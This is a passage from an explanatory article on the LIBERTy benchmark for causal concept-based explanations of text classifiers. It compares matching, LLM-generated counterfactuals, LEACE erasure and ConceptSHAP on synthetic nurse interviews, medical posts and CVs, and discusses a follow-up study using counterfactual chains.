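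Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found or inferred 97.9% of the intended concept values in the interviews with nurses and all of them in the medical posts, but only 84.7% in the CVs. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters out socially sensitive details. If a CV never mentions a concept, changing the concept's value may give the classifier nothing to react to. The annotators also rated how believable each counterfactual was as the same person's text in a parallel world, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5.

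### Three datasets and five models

| Dataset | Texts | Label | Concepts | Average words | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | Gender, age, race, years as a nurse, licence, department, seniority | 351 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong | 311 | 932 |
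| CV screening | Personal statements | Three grades of applicant | The eight in the example above, counting gender, race and age | 313 | 998 |

The workplace violence graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In that graph and the CV graph, demographic concepts influence professional ones, which influence the label. In the disease graph, the label is the disease, which causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom doesn't change the true disease. The only arrows between symptoms run from light sensitivity and nasal congestion to headache.

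Three of the five explained models were trained for their task on LIBERTy texts: DeBERTa-v3 (a 2020s successor to BERT), Google's T5, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 74%. The other two, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, answered from a prompt without this training. Each dataset has 1,500 texts for training and testing the explained models and another 500 for the explanation methods, with no counterfactuals in either group.

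Toker and colleagues published the study in the *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. The scores below come from the January 2026 preprint, and the published abstract has the same conclusions.

### Scoring the order of effects

LIBERTy uses the average of CEBaB's three distances as its error distance. It also scores order-faithfulness by how often an explanation method gets the order right for individual texts. Gat and colleagues had defined order-faithfulness as a property that a method either has or lacks.

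For a given text, take two concept changes, such as more education and more work experience. Let Δ be the reference effect of the first minus that of the second, and let Δ̂ be the same difference between the estimates. Both have one entry for each of the *K* classes. The score is the share of entries with the same sign:

$$\mathrm{OF} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_k)=\operatorname{sign}(\hat\Delta_k)\big]$$

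Suppose the reference effects on the three grades are (−0.30, 0.10, 0.20) for education and (−0.10, −0.05, 0.15) for experience, so their difference Δ is (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05). A method estimates (−0.20, 0.15, 0.05) for education and (−0.05, −0.05, 0.10) for experience, so Δ̂ is (−0.15, 0.20, −0.05). Two of the three signs agree, so the score is 0.67. The benchmark averages this score over texts and pairs of changes.

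Multiplying all of a method's estimates by ten wouldn't change the score, so it suits methods whose importance scores have no natural unit. But misordering two nearly equal effects lowers the score as much as misordering two very different ones. Adding the same error to every estimate doesn't change the score either, because the error cancels in the subtraction. Random signs would score about 0.5.

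### Results for single texts

The task-tuned encoder in the table is a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label. All the matching methods averaged the three best matches. For generation, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each text, with instructions to keep the confounders fixed and let the mediators change.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
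| Matching, task-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Generation ranks last overall, in large part because of its results on the disease posts. On the other two datasets, its average error is about the same as for matching with a general encoder. For GPT-4o on CVs, generation has the lowest error, at 0.43, compared with 0.50 for the best matching method. An error of 0.5 is hard to judge because the comparison doesn't include random matches or an estimate of zero as baselines.

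Generation's order-faithfulness for Llama on the disease posts was 0.10, far below what random signs would give. A method can score this low by estimating the same effect for both changes, because the difference between its estimates is then zero and can't match a positive or negative true difference. This would happen if Gemini's edits usually left Llama's output unchanged. If so, the edits changed too little, rather than changing the wrong thing.

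### Erasure on the disease posts

Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on disease detection, where removing a concept has a clear meaning (the patient doesn't have the symptom). They used only the three trained models because LEACE needs access to a model's internals. LEACE had an error of 0.65 and an order-faithfulness of 0.46. Generation had 0.67 and 0.36 on the same posts, but its averages also include Llama and GPT-4o, which make its results worse. The table uses the same three models for every method.

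| Method | Error, DeBERTa | Error, T5 | Error, Qwen | Average error | Average order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Generation | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Matching, task-tuned encoder | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

LEACE beat generation on T5, tied with it on DeBERTa and did much worse on Qwen. These results are weak evidence about LEACE itself because, according to the study's appendix, the researchers fitted the eraser to vectors from each model's final layer but applied it to the input embeddings. LEACE's guarantee holds only for the vectors it was fitted to, so the edit may have left the symptom in place and damaged other information. Erasure also corresponds only to changes to "absent". If the scores include other changes, such as mild to strong, LEACE had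 the same disadvantage here that erasure had on CEBaB.

### Ranking the concepts for a whole model

Many users want a single list of the concepts that matter most to a classifier. To get a reference list, Toker and colleagues calculate CaCE for each concept change, add up its absolute values over the classes, and average over the changes. The global score is the share of concept pairs that a method puts in the same order as the reference list. The figures below are averages of the scores for individual models.

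| Method | Violence | Disease | CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, task-tuned encoder | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Matching, ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Matching, Approx | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Generation | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LEACE (three models) | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP (three models) | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so ordering one pair wrongly lowers a model's score by almost 0.05, and the top two methods are practically tied on disease. ConceptSHAP did worse than random guessing. Generation again failed mainly on disease. On the nurse interviews, generation ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly for GPT-4o, as many as the task-tuned encoder did.

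A method can rank concepts well overall and still get the top few wrong. For GPT-4o on CVs, the three most important concepts are work experience, education and race. The task-tuned encoder's top three had age in place of race, and generation's had socioeconomic status, so an auditor using either list to look for racial bias would have missed it.

### How strongly the models react to demographic concepts

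The structural model also gives each concept's effect on the true label, so the researchers could compare it with the concept's effect on each classifier's prediction. Each figure is the average of the absolute changes summed over the three classes, and can range from 0 to 2.

| | Race, violence | Gender, violence | Age, violence | Race, CVs | Gender, CVs | Age, CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
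| True label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Gender and age in both datasets, and race in CVs, affected GPT-4o's predictions much less than they affected the true label. Toker and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to ignore such attributes. But race in the nurse interviews affected its predictions more than it affected the true label. GPT-4o was also about as insensitive to certificates (0.23) and volunteering (0.25) in CVs as it was to gender, and developers would have little reason to train a hiring model to ignore those.

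A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama were never given the invented equations. In this dataset, for example, older nurses face much less violence, and neither model had that information. There was no reason to expect them to match the true effects, whereas Qwen had been trained on 1,500 labelled texts.

Llama's figures for the interviews are between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department, even though the true effect of department is 1.23. Llama may have been responding mostly to the incidental rewording that comes with every regenerated text. If so, we can conclude little about demographics in particular from its low sensitivity.

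### Why the ranking of methods reversed

On CEBaB, generation had an error of about 0.3 with one counterpart, and the encoder tuned to predict the rating did no better than random matching, at 0.66. On LIBERTy, the task-tuned encoder is best and generation is worst. Toker and colleagues attribute this difference to the source of the reference texts. People and language models both make a counterfactual by changing a few words of the original text, so methods that edit like a person may score better on CEBaB. LIBERTy's references come from the causal model, and its matches come from texts that the same process produced.

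The published text pairs fit the first half of this account, because GPT-4o rewrites far more than a human editor would. But this doesn't show that the generated edits were poor counterfactuals. If GPT-4o adds a claim about leading teams and Gemini doesn't, Gemini's estimate has a larger error because its edit isolates the concept better. Matching can't predict the new claim either, so accidental rewording alone doesn't explain why matching does better.

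Mediators can't be the main reason generation did poorly on LIBERTy. They seem a plausible cause because CEBaB's graph has no arrows between concepts, while in LIBERTy a change of gender can alter a person's education and certificates, and a language model that doesn't know the equations can't propagate these changes correctly. But generation did worst on the disease posts, where almost no changes spread from one symptom to another. Better causal instructions also helped little on CVs. For the three trained models, the error was 0.59 when the prompt mentioned only the change and 0.54 with the best prompt, compared with 0.28 for the task-tuned encoder. Approx and ConVecs also beat generation, although both try to hold mediators fixed.

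Length may matter more. An OpenTable review might mention the service once, but a 300-word post can describe a symptom, mention its effect on work and refer to it again in a remark about birdwatching. Gemini has to change every trace, and any it misses would shrink the estimated effect. This fits the signs that its edits changed too little, though no experiment has varied length while keeping everything else the same.

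The task-tuned encoder succeeds partly because it resembles the models being explained. Both the encoder and one of the explained classifiers are DeBERTa models trained to predict the label.

| Explained model | Error, task-tuned encoder | Error, ConVecs | Error, generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
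| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The encoder's lead over ConVecs is 0.18 for DeBERTa but only 0.04 for GPT-4o. The result for a large commercial model is therefore likely to be closer to 0.48 than to 0.16. Resemblance doesn't explain the whole reversal, though, because ConVecs also has a lower average error than generation for all five models.

The encoder's error for DeBERTa on the nurse interviews was surprisingly low, at 0.11. On CEBaB, this kind of encoder tended to choose texts with similar ratings, which pushed its estimates towards zero. On the nurse interviews, DeBERTa's outputs changed by an average of 0.69 in total when a concept changed. With three classes, an estimate of zero would have an error of roughly 0.28 or more, even if the cosine distance contributed nothing.

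It must therefore have found matches whose predictions differed from the original's by about the right amount. It could do this if its vectors still distinguished between reasons for a prediction, such as age and department, but ConVecs compares those concepts directly and had an error of 0.27. The code is public, and rerunning it and recording which concepts the chosen matches shared with the original would help explain the result.

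### Do synthetic texts favour matching?

LIBERTy's texts favour matching in several ways. GPT-4o wrote both the test texts and the pool of candidates, so they have the same style. The texts usually state the concepts openly (one nurse says "I'm 43 years old"), and classifiers trained on just 500 texts identified concept values with 90% to 96% accuracy. LIBERTy draws personas and templates independently of the concepts, so differences in style between matched texts are random and shrink when the method averages three matches.

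The datasets also have no hidden confounders among the inputs. Every common cause of two concepts is either another listed concept or, in the disease data, the label itself, so a method that matches on the listed concepts can adjust for nearly all confounding. But in real CVs, applicants from wealthy families may have both better degrees and more polished prose, and a matching method with no label for prose quality would attribute the effect of the prose to the degree. A rewrite that keeps the applicant's own prose avoids this error, so LIBERTy does not test a problem that generation handles better than matching.

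Toker and colleagues argue that synthetic texts are good enough because the benchmark tests explanations of a classifier, not of the world. This argument justifies the reference effects, but it doesn't mean that the best method on these texts will also be the best on real ones, since matching depends on the pool of texts as well as on the classifier.

### Newer models and more careful rewriting

GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the Gemini model that wrote the edits all date from 2024. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used LIBERTy's disease posts with three newer models: Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3 14B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked each model to name the concepts behind its diagnoses, then to rewrite posts, changing one concept at a time. They used the results to draw a causal graph of how the model reaches a diagnosis.

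The concepts the models generated matched the symptoms in LIBERTy's own causal graph, but each model connected them differently. A simple classifier given only the direct causes in a model's graph predicted that model's diagnosis with 63% to 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 56% to 61% for other sets of concepts. This result modestly supports the graphs but doesn't test whether a symptom's estimated effect is the right size.

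Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' rewriting procedure may be more useful for the comparison with matching. After each rewrite, the model labels the concepts again and keeps the new text only if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two others changed. Otherwise it gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. This should catch edits that leave traces of a symptom, but the same model writes and checks the text, so it can miss its own mistakes. They didn't compare the rewritten posts with LIBERTy's counterfactuals, which would show how much of generation's error on the disease posts comes from careless editing.
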